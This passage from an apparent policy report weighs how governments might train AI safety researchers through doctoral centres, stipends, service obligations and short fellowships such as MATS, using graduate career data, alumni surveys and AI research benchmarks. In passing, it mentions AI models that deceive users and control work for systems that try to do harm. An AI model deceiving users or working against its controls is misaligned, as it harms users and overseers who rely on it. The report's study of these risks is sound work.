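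A thesis on biased hiring software would fit at STAI but would address neither question. The fund also had a safeguard against relabelling. Each shortlisted applicant was to spend four weeks improving the full proposal with a "research sponsor" assigned by the fund. A sponsor who knows the field should be able to spot a familiar project with "alignment" added to the title, whereas a doctoral centre's reviewers judge a plan for 50 or 60 theses that nobody has yet proposed.

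The timetable was also short, allowing less than four months from the launch to the funding decisions, compared with well over a year for EPSRC's 2023 round of doctoral centres. A shorter timetable lets a funder choose topics later, which is a large advantage in a subject where the most advanced models change every few months.

The fund accepted applications from universities, charities and companies, so a PhD student would normally benefit through an advisor's project. The money might pay for a research assistantship, but computing could matter more, since Amazon's contribution was meant to allow experiments that academics can't usually run. A student could combine a stipend from a doctoral centre with computing from an alignment grant, and it would be hard to get both from either source alone.

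The call also invited researchers who had never considered alignment. If AI researchers resemble the medical scientists Myers studied, most applicants will already work on related topics. But each professor who moves into alignment could supervise students in the field for years.

£15 million would cover four years of stipend and fees for almost 140 students at UK minimum rates. Those students would receive training that project grants do not guarantee, and some would later become supervisors. But they would take at least four years to finish, and if STAI's record is a guide, only about one in eleven would work on alignment.

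### Are these centres too far from frontier AI?

Someone worried mainly about the most advanced models could fairly call STAI a poor investment. Verification research has mostly dealt with networks far smaller than a large language model, and rules for a delivery robot do not obviously help control a system that can write its own software. The same criticism may apply to SAINTS, because its proposal came after the release of ChatGPT but still takes its main examples from driving and medicine.

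However, the people who designed these centres were trying to solve a different problem, which is that hospitals and air traffic services are adopting AI now, and failures there could kill people even if the systems aren't especially clever or deceptive. A government has good reason to fund that work, perhaps more than alignment, because AI companies already employ alignment researchers and have less reason to fund a study of cancer screening in one region.

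Some of the methods could also carry over. A company that wants to release a powerful model has to argue from incomplete evidence that it is safe enough, and keep that argument up to date as the model and its users change. York trains people to make this kind of argument about other machines. Honarvar moved from testing machine learning in general to testing language models that write code, which shows that a student can make such a switch during a PhD, at least when the method is testing.

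A broad remit also makes it easier to find supervisors. In 2018, finding enough established supervisors in the UK who worked on the alignment of advanced models would have been very hard. King's and Imperial could find enough by including experts in logic, planning and argumentation. A funder that wanted a narrower centre today would probably have to accept a smaller one or spread it over several universities.

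But a broad safety programme does not automatically produce alignment research. About nine in ten STAI students worked on something other than alignment, although the programme had safety in its name and courses, and its supervisors had signed up to the theme. A government that wants alignment theses should ask for them in the call for proposals and check the projects before the students start.

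## Does industry pull graduates away from the topics they were funded to study?

Most people who finish a computing PhD in the US go to work for a company, but they don't necessarily give up the subject they were funded to study. A graduate can test AI systems for dangerous behaviour at a company, or drop the subject while staying at a university. Companies can affect what graduates work on by hiring them before they finish, influencing their choice of thesis topic, or giving them other work after hiring them, and the evidence is different for each.

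### Where the graduates go

The Computing Research Association asks North American departments about their graduates every year in its Taulbee Survey. In the 2025 survey, US departments knew what 1,515 of their new computing PhDs were doing. Of these, 61.7% had gone into industry, 32.2% into academia and 2.9% into government, and 0.7% were unemployed. The departments had lost track of another 578. With those graduates included, industry's share would be between 45%, if none had joined companies, and 72%, if all had.

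Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses the same survey to count new PhDs in the US and Canada who specialised in AI. The table leaves out the few who were self-employed, unemployed or doing something else.

| New AI PhDs going into | 2010 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 76 | 280 | 278 | 288 |
| Academia | 72 | 79 | 103 | 145 |
| Government | 6 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Industry's share | 49% | 77% | 72% | 65% |

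Companies hired almost the same number of AI graduates in 2024 as in 2022, while universities hired nearly twice as many. Fortune (2025) reports that 70% of a broader group of AI-related PhDs took private-sector jobs in 2023.

The shift towards universities may already be over. Among the 63 departments that answered CRA's survey every year, industry's share of all computing PhDs fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose back to 61.4% in 2025. Technology companies laid off many people in 2022 and 2023, so some graduates may have taken university posts while they waited for hiring to recover.

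Universities could not have employed most of these graduates anyway. According to the National Academies, 13.8% of computing PhDs with definite plans in 2023 were going into tenure-track jobs, which are or can become permanent and usually involve supervising PhD students. Departments that award doctorates expected to hire about 500 tenure-track faculty a year, and in 2021 and 2022 they filled about 85% of their openings. A funder that wants more of its graduates to stay in universities would therefore have to pay for posts as well as PhDs.

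"Industry" also covers many kinds of work. At Edinburgh's centre for biomedical AI, 42% of graduates went into industry. AI4BI CDT lists employers including the drug companies Novartis and AstraZeneca and some drug-design start-ups, so many of these graduates are probably still working on biomedical AI. A safety centre could also send 42% of its graduates into industry but lose most of them to other subjects, because fewer companies need safety researchers than need people who can apply AI to biology.

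### How much more do companies pay?

Jiang, Staudt and Weinberg (2023), in *A Tale of Two Fields?*, matched US tax records to the dissertations of 12,450 people who earned science and engineering PhDs between 2004 and 2015 and had been paid from research grants as students. Those who went into industry (defined to include government and charities) earned an average of $83,540 in their first year. Those in postdoctoral posts earned $36,130, about the current stipend for an NSF graduate fellow.

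The pay gap grew over time. Three years after the PhD, mathematicians who had gone into industry were earning $146,700, while those who had started in postdoctoral posts were earning $53,000. Making up the difference for ten mathematicians would have cost a funder almost $1 million a year.

The study somewhat exaggerates the gap, because its data lacked job titles and it treated low-paid university employees as postdocs. It also has no separate category for computer science. But its data predate the recent competition for AI researchers, and the National Academies committee found that a shortage of AI and security specialists had since pushed their pay above that of other computing researchers. The gap in AI is probably bigger now. US government laboratories have particular trouble competing because law or policy usually fixes their salaries.

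People also leave universities for reasons other than pay. In *The declining interest in an academic career* (2017), Roach and Sauermann followed 854 science and engineering PhD students at 39 US universities. A quarter of the students lost all interest in an academic career during the PhD. This was partly because what they wanted from a job had changed and no longer matched what academics do. Their expectations about the number of academic jobs did not explain the loss of interest.

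Someone who dislikes writing grant applications might not stay at a university even for more money, but they might happily do safety research at a government institute or a charity. A funder could help by making sure such jobs exist. Whether a safety job inside an AI company counts as a success is a separate question.

### Do students leave early?

Nobody knows how many AI students abandon a PhD for a job. The National Academies committee found that no one collects the figures that would show whether US computing programmes have a dropout problem, and it asked NSF to start collecting them. The only UK evidence is EPSRC's anecdotal report of students leaving its training centres for jobs with the centres' partners.

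A student who leaves a doctorate in the third year to join a company's safety team still ends up in safety research, and may be more useful there. But the funder loses the thesis, and the student may never be able to supervise students, since universities nearly always require a doctorate for that.

High industry pay could also discourage people from starting a doctorate, but any such effect is not yet visible in US applications. In the departments that CRA followed, applications from US students rose from 4,444 in 2022 to 6,419 in 2025, and those from international students rose from 15,469 to 29,071. Some of the increase may come from the same people applying to more departments. But new enrolments in computer science fell 15% in 2025, so the departments were turning away more applications and taking fewer students. That fits the National Academies committee's view that places were scarcer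 than applicants.

### Choosing a thesis that employers want

A student may also keep the funded place but move the thesis towards something a company will pay for. The funder would not count this as a departure. For example, a student at a safety centre might choose a project on making large language models more reliable over one on proving that small networks behave safely, because more companies are hiring for work on language models.

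Jiang and colleagues measured how close each dissertation was to what companies were patenting. They first gave every word in a document a weight:

weight = (times the word appears ÷ all words in the document) × log(all documents ÷ documents containing the word)

As in Myers's measure, rare words get more weight. A word that appears in 1% of documents gets about 6.6 times the weight of one that appears in half of them, if a document uses both equally often. This study then compared each dissertation's weights with those of each patent, using the same cosine formula as the French study of advisors, and kept the 1,000 closest patents. Of those, it used only patents granted in the year of the PhD or the four years before.

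Finally, they averaged the scores for each company, and then averaged the company scores for each industry. If a dissertation scores 0.9 and 0.7 against two patents owned by the same company, that company's score is 0.8. If the only other company in the industry scores 0.5, the industry's score is 0.65.

Graduates who left academia were more likely to join industries that scored higher for similarity to their subject. After allowing for field, year and other differences, a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity raised the chance of joining a particular narrow industry by about 16%. Three years after the PhD the figure was 22%, perhaps because graduates moved towards their subject over time or because those in closely related jobs were more likely to stay. Graduates in more closely related industries also earned about 3.4% more at first and 5% more after three years.

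These results could mean that companies hire people for what they already know, or that students write dissertations to get the jobs they want. The paper warns against reading the link as cause and effect because of this second possibility. In the first case, a funder who pays for safety theses would get graduates suited to safety jobs, provided there are any. In the second, students will already have adjusted their topics to suit existing jobs by the time they graduate.

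The 5% extra pay for staying close to the thesis is tiny compared with the extra pay for leaving the university, so it is unlikely to stop anyone from taking a much better-paid job on a different subject. Of the roughly 5,700 people sorted by pay and closeness, about 2,200 went into well-paid industries that were further than average from their dissertations. Some of them were surely still using their training, as physicists do when they build financial models. But safety graduates could likewise use what they learned about neural networks to work on something other than safety.

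Patents are also a poor guide to companies' demand for safety work. A company may badly want someone who can find out whether its model deceives users, yet hold no patents on the subject.

### Do graduates keep working on AI?

The best evidence on what happens to AI students' topics after the PhD comes from France. Boutros, Diodati and colleagues (2025), in *Does training in AI affect PhD students' careers?*, followed 35,492 people who earned STEM doctorates between 2010 and 2018. They counted someone as trained in AI if the thesis title or abstract contained a term from a list of AI keywords, after checking for overly general terms. This gave 2,555 AI students, 1,192 of them in computer science.

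AI students differ from other students in ways that could affect their careers. For instance, they are much more likely to have a supervisor who already worked on AI. The study therefore estimated each student's chance of writing an AI thesis from the supervisor's record, the university and the year of graduation. It then paired each AI student with someone in the same discipline who had a similar chance but had written about something else. This method, called propensity score matching, makes the two groups alike in everything the study measured, but it cannot do the same for unmeasured traits such as ambition or the desire to be rich.

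They then looked for papers and patents from two to six years after the thesis. Anyone with at least one paper or patent counted as having a research career. Every row after the first covers only these people.

| | Computer science, AI thesis | Computer science, matched | Other disciplines, AI thesis | Other disciplines, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research career | 39% | 38% | 51% | 52% |
| Worked only for private organisations | 8% | 11% | 9% | 8% |
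| Average number of papers | 3.92 | 4.35 | 5.45 | 5.22 |
| Average number of AI papers | 1.43 | 0.65 | 1.21 | 0.27 |
| Citations per paper | 16.9 | 9.8 | 15.2 | 12.1 |
| At least one patent | 10% | 11% | 14% | 10% |

AI training made no detectable difference to whether people stayed in research. Those who stayed published more than twice as many AI papers as their matches in computer science, and more than four times as many as their matches in other disciplines. Their work also attracted more citations. Boutros and colleagues conclude that graduates keep doing what they were trained to do.

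The effect is limited, since even among the computer scientists with AI theses, only a bit over a third of their publications were about AI. Some of the difference may also come from people who were already interested in AI before the PhD and would have worked on it whatever their thesis topic.

AI-trained computer scientists were less likely than their matches to work only for private organisations (8% against 11%). This is the most surprising result but also the weakest, because the gap is only about 14 people in groups of 463, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The authors suggest that French companies had little demand for AI specialists in those years, and that AI theses in computer science were less applied than AI theses in other fields.

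The study's measure of a research career may miss much of what a safety funder worries about. It counts someone who joins a company and never publishes or patents as having left research, even if they do research all day. The authors checked 100 graduates by hand, using sources such as LinkedIn. The measure classified 88 correctly but missed 10 of the 58 who had research careers. If AI graduates were more likely than others to take secretive company jobs, the study could fail to detect a brain drain.

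### Does this still hold after the boom in language models?

The French study covers graduates through 2018 and tracks their careers mostly in the years before ChatGPT. Companies now want AI researchers far more than they did then, so the study's finding that AI training does not lead people into private research seems unlikely to hold today, in France or elsewhere.

Industry's share of AI graduates in North America fell between 2022 and 2024, so the figures don't show a simple rush into industry. Companies may have competed fiercely for a few people and hired the rest at about the old rate.

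The finding that people continue with AI is more likely to still hold, because someone who has spent four years learning a subject has good reason to keep using it. Demand for specialists can even keep graduates on a narrow topic. The National Academies committee reports that Amazon has hired hundreds of experts in automated reasoning, including 97 interns with doctorates in 2024. Automated reasoning, which uses programs to prove things about other programs, is close to what many STAI students learned at King's and Imperial. Graduates who took such a job could continue much of their thesis work.

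But "AI" is a much broader topic than "AI safety". In the French data, a graduate who went from explaining a neural network's decisions to making it run faster would count as having stayed on topic. The study therefore can't show how many safety graduates stay in safety research, and no comparable study of them exists.

AI-Edu, a project funded by France's national research agency (ANR), may provide better French data. It covers everyone who earned a STEM doctorate in France from 2000 to 2022, and the most recent graduates started their first jobs during the boom. If the researchers can separate safety theses from other AI theses, they could test whether company demand pulls people from one to the other.

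### Companies hire supervisors too

Industry can also reduce the number of funded students who work on safety by hiring their potential supervisors. From 2011 to 2020, US departments that award computing doctorates hired 2,197 tenured and tenure-track academics and lost 1,461, including retirees, a net gain of about one for every three hired.

The National Academies committee notes that academics in computing left at about the same rate as those in other subjects, so companies do not seem to have drawn away an unusual number of them in that decade. However, part-time and temporary company jobs have become much more common. Some departments near technology hubs reported that up to a quarter of their academics were working temporarily in industry.

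Academics told the committee that these arrangements were good for them on balance, because they brought money, computing and collaborators. A safety professor who spends two days a week at an AI company may be able to give a student access to experiments that no university could afford. But the professor also has less time for students and may start to prefer projects the company likes. In a field with only a few dozen suitable supervisors, losing five to full-time company jobs would remove places for perhaps 25 students.

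### Graduates who leave the country

A government may pay for a PhD whose benefits go abroad. Of the new US computing PhDs whose location CRA knew in 2025, 92.9% took their first job in the US, but between 20% and 30% of US-trained AI PhDs who stay active in research leave the country within 15 years.

How much it matters when graduates move abroad depends on what the government wanted. If it hoped to reduce the risks of AI in general, a published method for detecting deception is just as useful when its author lives abroad. But if it wanted people to staff its own safety institute or supervise its next students, it has lost them. Even fewer graduates are eligible for security work in the US, because clearances require citizenship and most new computing PhDs are on temporary visas.

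Departures from the US may be about to rise. In the survey by Azoulay and colleagues, 72% of young scientists expected to stay in the country, while 93% recalled expecting to stay six months earlier, before the cuts, according to AAU, an association of research universities. The survey asked for both answers at the same time, so anger about the cuts may have inflated the earlier figure.

A company can also draw people away from a country's own institutions without moving them abroad. Meta's AI research laboratory in Paris has hosted more than 120 researchers and PhD students since 2015. *Career Paths of Former META FAIR Researchers*, a report by the French consultancy Asterès, found that 93% of the laboratory's former members were still in France. Of the students who had finished their theses by the end of 2024, 62% had moved elsewhere in the local AI sector. France kept most of these people,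 but an American company had provided much of their training and would have had a say in what they worked on.

### Would higher stipends help?

The UK is trying to make PhDs more competitive with technology jobs. Starting in 2026, its TechExpert pilot raises the stipend to £31,000, from the UKRI minimum of £21,805, for students at selected doctoral centres who qualify for home fees (typically British and Irish). The pilot will cost £48.4 million and support 500 students, according to the University of Edinburgh's *TechExpert* (2025).

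According to the government's *TechExpert* page, the scheme aims to make a doctorate financially viable for talented graduates, including people who left research because they could not afford it. The scheme has since doubled in size and, according to *TechFirst PhD Support* (2026), will now cover 1,000 students over two yearly intakes. For entry in 2027, the University of Bristol's *Funding* page advertises £30,000, and students must help with outreach to encourage more people into technology.

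There are no results yet, because the first students began only in autumn 2026. Raising the stipend by almost half should make it easier to live on, and could well stop some students from leaving partway through. It seems less likely to change where they go afterwards, since the extra money stops when the PhD ends.

A top-up of £10,000 a year for four years adds £40,000 to the roughly £108,000 that a student's stipend and fees already cost. For the price of 100 students with the top-up, a government could fund about 137 without it. The top-up is probably worth it if good applicants are turning down places because of money, but more places would add more researchers if centres already reject plenty of good applicants, as some CDTs have done.

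The scheme is also not designed to favour safety. Its 39 participating centres include SAINTS, but also centres for machine learning systems, quantum computing and semiconductors, all on the same terms. A student choosing between a safety PhD at York and a machine learning PhD at Edinburgh gets £31,000 either way. To draw people towards safety, the government would have to pay more for safety places than for others, which would give departments a reason to relabel their projects as safety research.

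### Making graduates stay

A funder can also require graduates to work in a particular kind of job. The best-known example in computing is CyberCorps: Scholarship for Service, a US programme that pays cybersecurity students' fees and a stipend. In return, they must work in government for as long as they held the scholarship. If they don't, the scholarship becomes a loan.

The service obligation makes it expensive for graduates to leave government straight away, but it no longer binds them once they have served their two or three years. Someone who always meant to join a company can wait until then. A high placement rate just after graduation is therefore weak evidence of how many graduates will stay in government long term, although some who would never have considered a government job may find that they like it.

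The obligation also works only if the government has jobs to offer. In 2025, when the Trump administration cut federal hiring, some CyberCorps graduates who were willing to serve could not find qualifying jobs and faced having to repay their scholarships. A similar obligation would be riskier in AI safety, because far fewer public bodies employ safety researchers than cybersecurity staff.

An obligation to work in safety research, wherever the job is, would give graduates more options, but someone would have to decide which jobs qualify. A graduate who trains a company's language model to follow instructions more faithfully could argue that this is alignment research, and the company would agree. The funder would be enforcing a debt of perhaps £100,000 based on a definition that researchers dispute.

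Companies could also buy graduates out of the obligation, since an employer willing to pay several times a postdoctoral salary could cover the debt with a signing bonus. The obligation would then mainly bind graduates whom companies wanted less, and some of the strongest applicants might refuse the scholarship. A safer approach would be to offer graduates an optional funded research post in safety for two or three years after the PhD. This would cost more than a contract that forces people to stay, but those who accepted would want to do the work.

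## Are shorter research fellowships a faster way to train safety researchers?

If a government approved money for AI safety PhDs in 2027 and the first students started in autumn 2028, those in the UK would finish in 2032. In the US, where the median computing doctorate takes 5.7 years, most would finish in 2034 or later. If the programme had five yearly intakes, its last UK students would graduate in 2036.

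Some people in AI safety think a PhD takes too long. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by someone who started and then quit a doctorate on AI safety in Germany, warns that three to seven years is a long commitment if powerful AI may arrive soon. Gleave, Ortega and McGowan recommend the degree in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, but they estimate that learning to lead research takes about five years. That is unattractive to anyone who expects AI to transform the world within five years, though someone who expects it in ten would still have five years to contribute.

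### How fast is AI taking over research?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests whether AI models can design experiments and interpret the results, which is part of what a PhD teaches. It has eight open-ended AI research problems, on subjects such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model being tested describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent runs it and reports the results. Twenty-four human experts also tried the problems, at least two on each, with the same coding agent and the same limit of 40 hours on one AI chip.

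The main score is a ratio of computing time. If the best expert attempt reaches a result after 20 hours and a model reaches it after 10, the model scores 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The leading models' score has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before that.

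When Jaffe and Sherburn put this pace into an existing forecast, the AI Futures Model, its median date for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. By then, the first students in the imaginary programme would have been at university for about two months. Jaffe and Sherburn call the revised forecast a naive extrapolation, because it assumes that the trend continues and that frontier research resembles their tasks.

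There are reasons to doubt both assumptions. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no sign of speeding up. The tasks also came with a quick and reliable score, which real research seldom has. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, an earlier model's ratio fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure the drop is real. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose the problems, so they did not test whether a model can find a problem worth solving.

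Models may be weaker at that. Anthropic describes a separate test, TASTE, built from 92 pairs of safety research proposals. Human researchers agree with its preferred answers about 77% of the time, and *TASTE* reports that models did worse. But the humans agreed with each other more than chance would predict only after discussing their choices, which the models could not do. Newer models may also have caught up.

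### Is a PhD still worth starting?

Students can contribute before they graduate. In 2023, three students who had won privately funded safety fellowships the year before helped write a paper on the limits of training models from human feedback. Some of a programme's research would therefore appear by 2029 or 2030, though probably little of it in the first year.

The main argument for longer training is that it develops judgement. Testing an idea can take six months, but a good advisor can often tell within a week that it is unlikely to work. Gleave and colleagues argue that students gradually learn to make these assessments themselves by hearing many of them, along with the reasons. A commenter on their post adds that doctorates teach habits such as repeating an experiment with different random starting points, and says these habits are often missing from safety research by people without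 that training. Jaffe and Sherburn noticed the same weakness in one of the best AI models, which rarely repeated experiments. The strongest humans first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that.

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* agrees that a doctorate can build research judgement, but doubts that it reliably does. Some students see their supervisor once a week and wait months to learn whether a project worked. Gleave and colleagues concede that a PhD teaches students little about whether a result matters for safety, unless the people around them care about that question. Both posts draw heavily on personal experience, and each recommends roughly the path its main author took.

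Forecasts of AI progress may also be wrong. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* advises students to think more about whether a particular PhD suits them than about median forecasts. A government has to consider the whole range of possible dates. If it saw an even chance that AI would make new human researchers unnecessary by 2032, it should expect half as much from its graduates' careers, which is like doubling the price of each place. The places might still be worth funding if the field would otherwise run short of supervisors in the scenario where AI progresses more slowly. The government could also limit the loss by approving one intake at a time, but this would make it harder for universities to hire staff.

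### Twelve weeks with a mentor

The main alternative to a PhD is a fellowship of a few months. The best known is MATS, a non-profit programme that pairs fellows with experienced researchers, many of them at AI companies. Its next round runs from 19 January to 10 April 2027 in Berkeley and London. MATS pays fellows $6,400 a month, provides housing and meals, and allows up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects. If a government approved PhD funding in 2027, these fellows would finish before the first PhD students could enrol.

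In 2024, 36 fellows continued for another four months after a ten-week programme, usually with grants they had found elsewhere. About three quarters published something, and many told MATS that the extension was the only time they produced work they could show to others. So turning a project into a paper realistically takes closer to six months than three.

Short fellowships also recruit mentors who rarely supervise PhD students, such as safety researchers at companies. In summer 2026, MATS had about 100 mentors for about 120 fellows. A mentor who took a new fellow twice a year would train eight people in four years, about as long as one UK doctorate takes, though each fellow would get far less of the mentor's attention than a PhD student gets from a supervisor.

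### Do the fellows stay in safety research?

MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021-22 to summer 2023, and 72 replied, a response rate of 46%. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control (keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they try to), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, so MATS counts 78% as working on alignment. One person (1.4%) was working on capabilities.

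Alumni who had left the field had less reason to answer. The true share in alignment could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the people who didn't answer were in the field, to 90%, if all of them were. The capabilities figure is also sensitive to which responses are counted. MATS first published 7%, then removed people who were outside the survey's scope or had answered late. Counting the late answers would have given 4.1%.

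The categories are also loose. Of the three alumni who eventually chose "capabilities", one was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which is clearly capabilities work, but another was working on start-ups that MATS said were meant to help AI safety. "Independent research" need not be a paid job. MATS contacted the 2024 extension fellows about five months after they finished, and 18 of the 36 replied. Eleven of them were working full-time on safety, but six were independent researchers, three had no work, and only one had a job at a technical safety organisation. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, and MATS found no clear case of anyone with that plan succeeding.

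A later MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. MATS summarises it as showing 50% to 80% or more of each cohort at AI safety organisations, but its table gives 83% to 100%, and for one cohort puts 94% at safety organisations and 100% at frontier AI companies. These groups must overlap, so the survey provides no usable retention rate. Many respondents had also taken part in the programme only recently. MATS (2026) warns that the people who chose to answer were unusually engaged and successful, and treats the results as an upper bound.

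The most independent evidence comes from Christopher Clay, who collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships in AI safety and governance. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, he estimates that about 80% still work in AI safety. He produced the figure quickly, partly with AI tools, and said he had no formal definition of working in AI safety and was "eyeballing it a bit". In a reply on the post, he estimated that about 4.5% work at frontier AI companies outside their safety teams.

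Retention is probably lower than Clay's data suggest. He found only people who mentioned a fellowship on LinkedIn, perhaps a third to a half of all alumni. One commenter pointed out that he had 218 profiles from MATS, which claimed 446 alumni, and that people who leave safety may stop mentioning the fellowship. About 11% of the people he found had gone on to another fellowship, so some of those "still in safety" may have been in training rather than a job.

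MATS's own headline figure for alumni working in AI safety or security has also dropped, from 80% of those from before 2025 to 75% of those from before 2026. The two figures cover different groups of alumni and describe the work slightly differently, so the drop may not reflect a real change. In all these sources, most of the alumni who could be found stayed in or near the field, but none of the sources shows what happened to the rest.

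### What would they have done otherwise?

High retention is weaker evidence that a fellowship produces safety researchers if it picks people who were already committed. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and about 120 received offers. Applicants describe their motivation, and MATS recommends continuing to screen them on how well their ideas about reducing AI risk fit its own. In the first alumni survey, 30% said they would have come without any stipend. Such people might well have found another way into safety research.

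Many of them had also trained for years elsewhere. One in five people in that survey had a PhD, and another two in five had a master's degree. Between 20% and 28% of applicants had doctorates in the four rounds before summer 2026, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. Twelve weeks may be enough to redirect a trained researcher, but governments and universities had often paid for that earlier training.

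The alumni credit MATS with making a difference. In the first survey, 78% said their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without MATS. But "possibly" is a weak answer, and the most common type of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum. In the later survey, 32 people said MATS had improved their skills, 30 said it had strengthened their CV and 21 mentioned a mentor's reference. Better skills can add to the field's output, but a better CV may only help one safety researcher get a job that another would have taken.

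A PhD place could add more to the number of safety researchers than a job at a safety organisation would. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* notes that a safety student may take a PhD place from someone uninterested in safety, whereas a safety organisation would have hired another safety researcher instead. This is less true of a PhD centre that admits only safety students. No one has compared MATS fellows with similar applicants whom MATS rejected, so the size of its effect is unknown.

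### Privately funded PhDs in AI safety

Private funders have been paying for PhDs on AI risk for years, so they could in principle show whether those students stay in the field. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, pays fees for five years, a $40,000 annual stipend and $10,000 for research expenses. Its *Technical PhD Fellowships* lists 17 fellows and many of their papers, but gives no retention rate. One fellow, Zhijing Jin, is now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. The field needs people to follow that kind of career because it is short of supervisors.

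The institute defines safety narrowly. Work on preventing self-driving car crashes qualifies only if it is part of a plan to reduce existential risk, a rule that would exclude much of what students do at York and King's. Fellows must also agree to donate half their pay if, within two years of finishing, they join a company that the institute believes is racing to build highly advanced AI without pushing for strong regulation. This applies even to jobs on safety teams, which MATS would count as successes. The institute took no applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsidered the programme.

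Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, chose much more broadly. In 2019 it committed about $2.3 million over five years to eight PhD students selected from more than 175 applicants. *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* (2019) describes one fellow who wanted to make AI systems better aligned with people's values and another who was seeking ways to scale neural networks towards trillions of parameters. Open Philanthropy funded the second project, which is capabilities research, from a budget for risks from advanced AI. Catherine, a member of the funder's staff, wrote that most of its fellows were not early-career safety researchers. Their later jobs would therefore be poor evidence of whether safety PhDs keep people in the field.

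| | MATS | UK PhD | Future of Life Institute PhD | Open Philanthropy PhD, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks, sometimes extended | 4 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Cost per person | $19,200 stipend and at least $24,000 for computing, plus living costs | About £108,000, plus research costs | $210,000, plus fees | About $290,000 |
| Selection | About 5% of applicants | Varies by centre | Must plan to work on existential risk | Under 5% of applicants |
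| Still in safety | 75% to 80%, by MATS's own counts | No figure | No figure | No figure |

At $1.30 to the pound, the stipend and fees for a full UK PhD would cover the stipends and computing of about three MATS fellows. But MATS costs about five times as much per month as the PhD. Much of the difference is computing, which the PhD figure leaves out. Neither figure includes mentors' or supervisors' time.

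### A fellowship before the PhD

Many people do both a fellowship and a PhD. Four of the 18 extension fellows who replied to MATS were pursuing a PhD, and one respondent to the first survey was trying to turn an idea from the fellowship into a doctoral project at Imperial. A funder could encourage this by reserving some PhD places for people who have completed a fellowship. It could then judge applicants on safety research they had already done, and the students would already know whether they liked the work. Reserving every place would be a mistake, because it would exclude good applicants who could not spend three months in Berkeley or London.

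The traffic also runs the other way. One MATS alumnus planned to pause a PhD indefinitely to join a safety team at Anthropic.

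## Would more funded PhDs help safety research more than capabilities research?

A government that funds 100 PhDs in AI safety will probably also train some capabilities researchers. Whether the programme is still worthwhile depends on how much one more safety researcher matters compared with one more capabilities researcher, and on what the students would have done without the money.

### How small is the safety field?

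Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety research in 2025, and about 500 more on policy and other non-technical work. He listed the organisations he could find and estimated the staff of each, mostly from its website and publications. If a PhD programme eventually added 35 technical safety researchers, their number would grow by about 6%. The same 35 people would make little difference to capabilities research, since OpenAI alone had about 3,000 employees by 2025, though not all of them were researchers.

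There are almost certainly more safety researchers than McAleese counted. He counted organisations known for safety, so he missed people who study it elsewhere or part-time. He listed 10 technical staff at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, but someone there told him it had about 18. His list includes few Chinese groups and omits King's, Imperial and York, where the UK's two doctoral centres in AI safety are. One reader noticed that McAleese kept revising his figures for earlier years upwards, and guessed from this that his 2025 total was 50% to 100% too low. If so, 35 more people would be an increase of 3% to 4%.

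Safety may also be falling behind. Going by McAleese's data, the number of technical safety researchers grows by 21% a year. A commenter estimated 30% to 40% for capabilities, based on growth in AI companies' staff and in the number of machine-learning papers. The comparison is rough because AI companies also hire salespeople and lawyers.

### The ratio argument

A defender of MATS used invented numbers to explain why a training programme can help even if many of its graduates go into capabilities. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 people to each group. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1. The example is deliberately pessimistic, since in MATS's own surveys, far more alumni work in safety than in capabilities.

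With these starting numbers, a programme improves the ratio if it sends fewer than ten people into capabilities for every one it sends into safety. A MATS staff member has suggested that the break-even point is closer to 100 to 1, while accepting that 10 to 1 "isn't crazy". Neither figure comes from a measurement, and MATS staff have an interest in a high one.

It isn't obvious why the ratio should matter at all. People who worry about advanced AI want safety researchers to solve certain problems before AI becomes dangerous, and a ratio does not solve anything. But a simple model gives a reason to care about it. Suppose that AI becomes dangerous once capabilities researchers have done a fixed amount of work. Then

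safety work done in time = safety researchers × (work needed to reach danger ÷ capabilities researchers)

If AI becomes dangerous after a fixed amount of capabilities work, the amount of safety work done by then depends only on the ratio of safety researchers to capabilities researchers. For example, if it takes 100,000 researcher-years, 10,000 capabilities researchers would get there in 10 years, and 1,000 safety researchers would do 10,000 researcher-years of work in that time. Adding 500 researchers to each group would bring the danger about six months sooner, but the safety researchers would have done almost 14,300 researcher-years of work by then.

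A single PhD programme would have a much smaller effect on the date. If it added 40 people to the 10,000 capabilities researchers, a danger ten years away would arrive about two weeks earlier. The effect would probably be even smaller in practice, because progress in AI also depends on chips, and new researchers have to share them.

### When speed matters more than the ratio

In the model, safety research goes twice as fast with twice as many people, but in practice some of it can't be sped up by adding people. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether a safeguard still works after a year of use has to wait a year.

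Governments also need time to pass laws and negotiate treaties, and companies need time to fix vulnerable software. Someone who expects most of the protection to come from these measures will care about when advanced AI arrives and give less weight to the number of safety papers published before then. For that person, the harm from even a small acceleration might outweigh the benefit of more alignment theses.

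The argument also assumes that people stay in one field. A graduate can spend three years on safety and then take what they learned about how models work to a capabilities team. Some people move from capabilities to safety, but nobody has measured how many PhD graduates move in either direction. Safety training might make capabilities researchers more careful, or just better at capabilities work.

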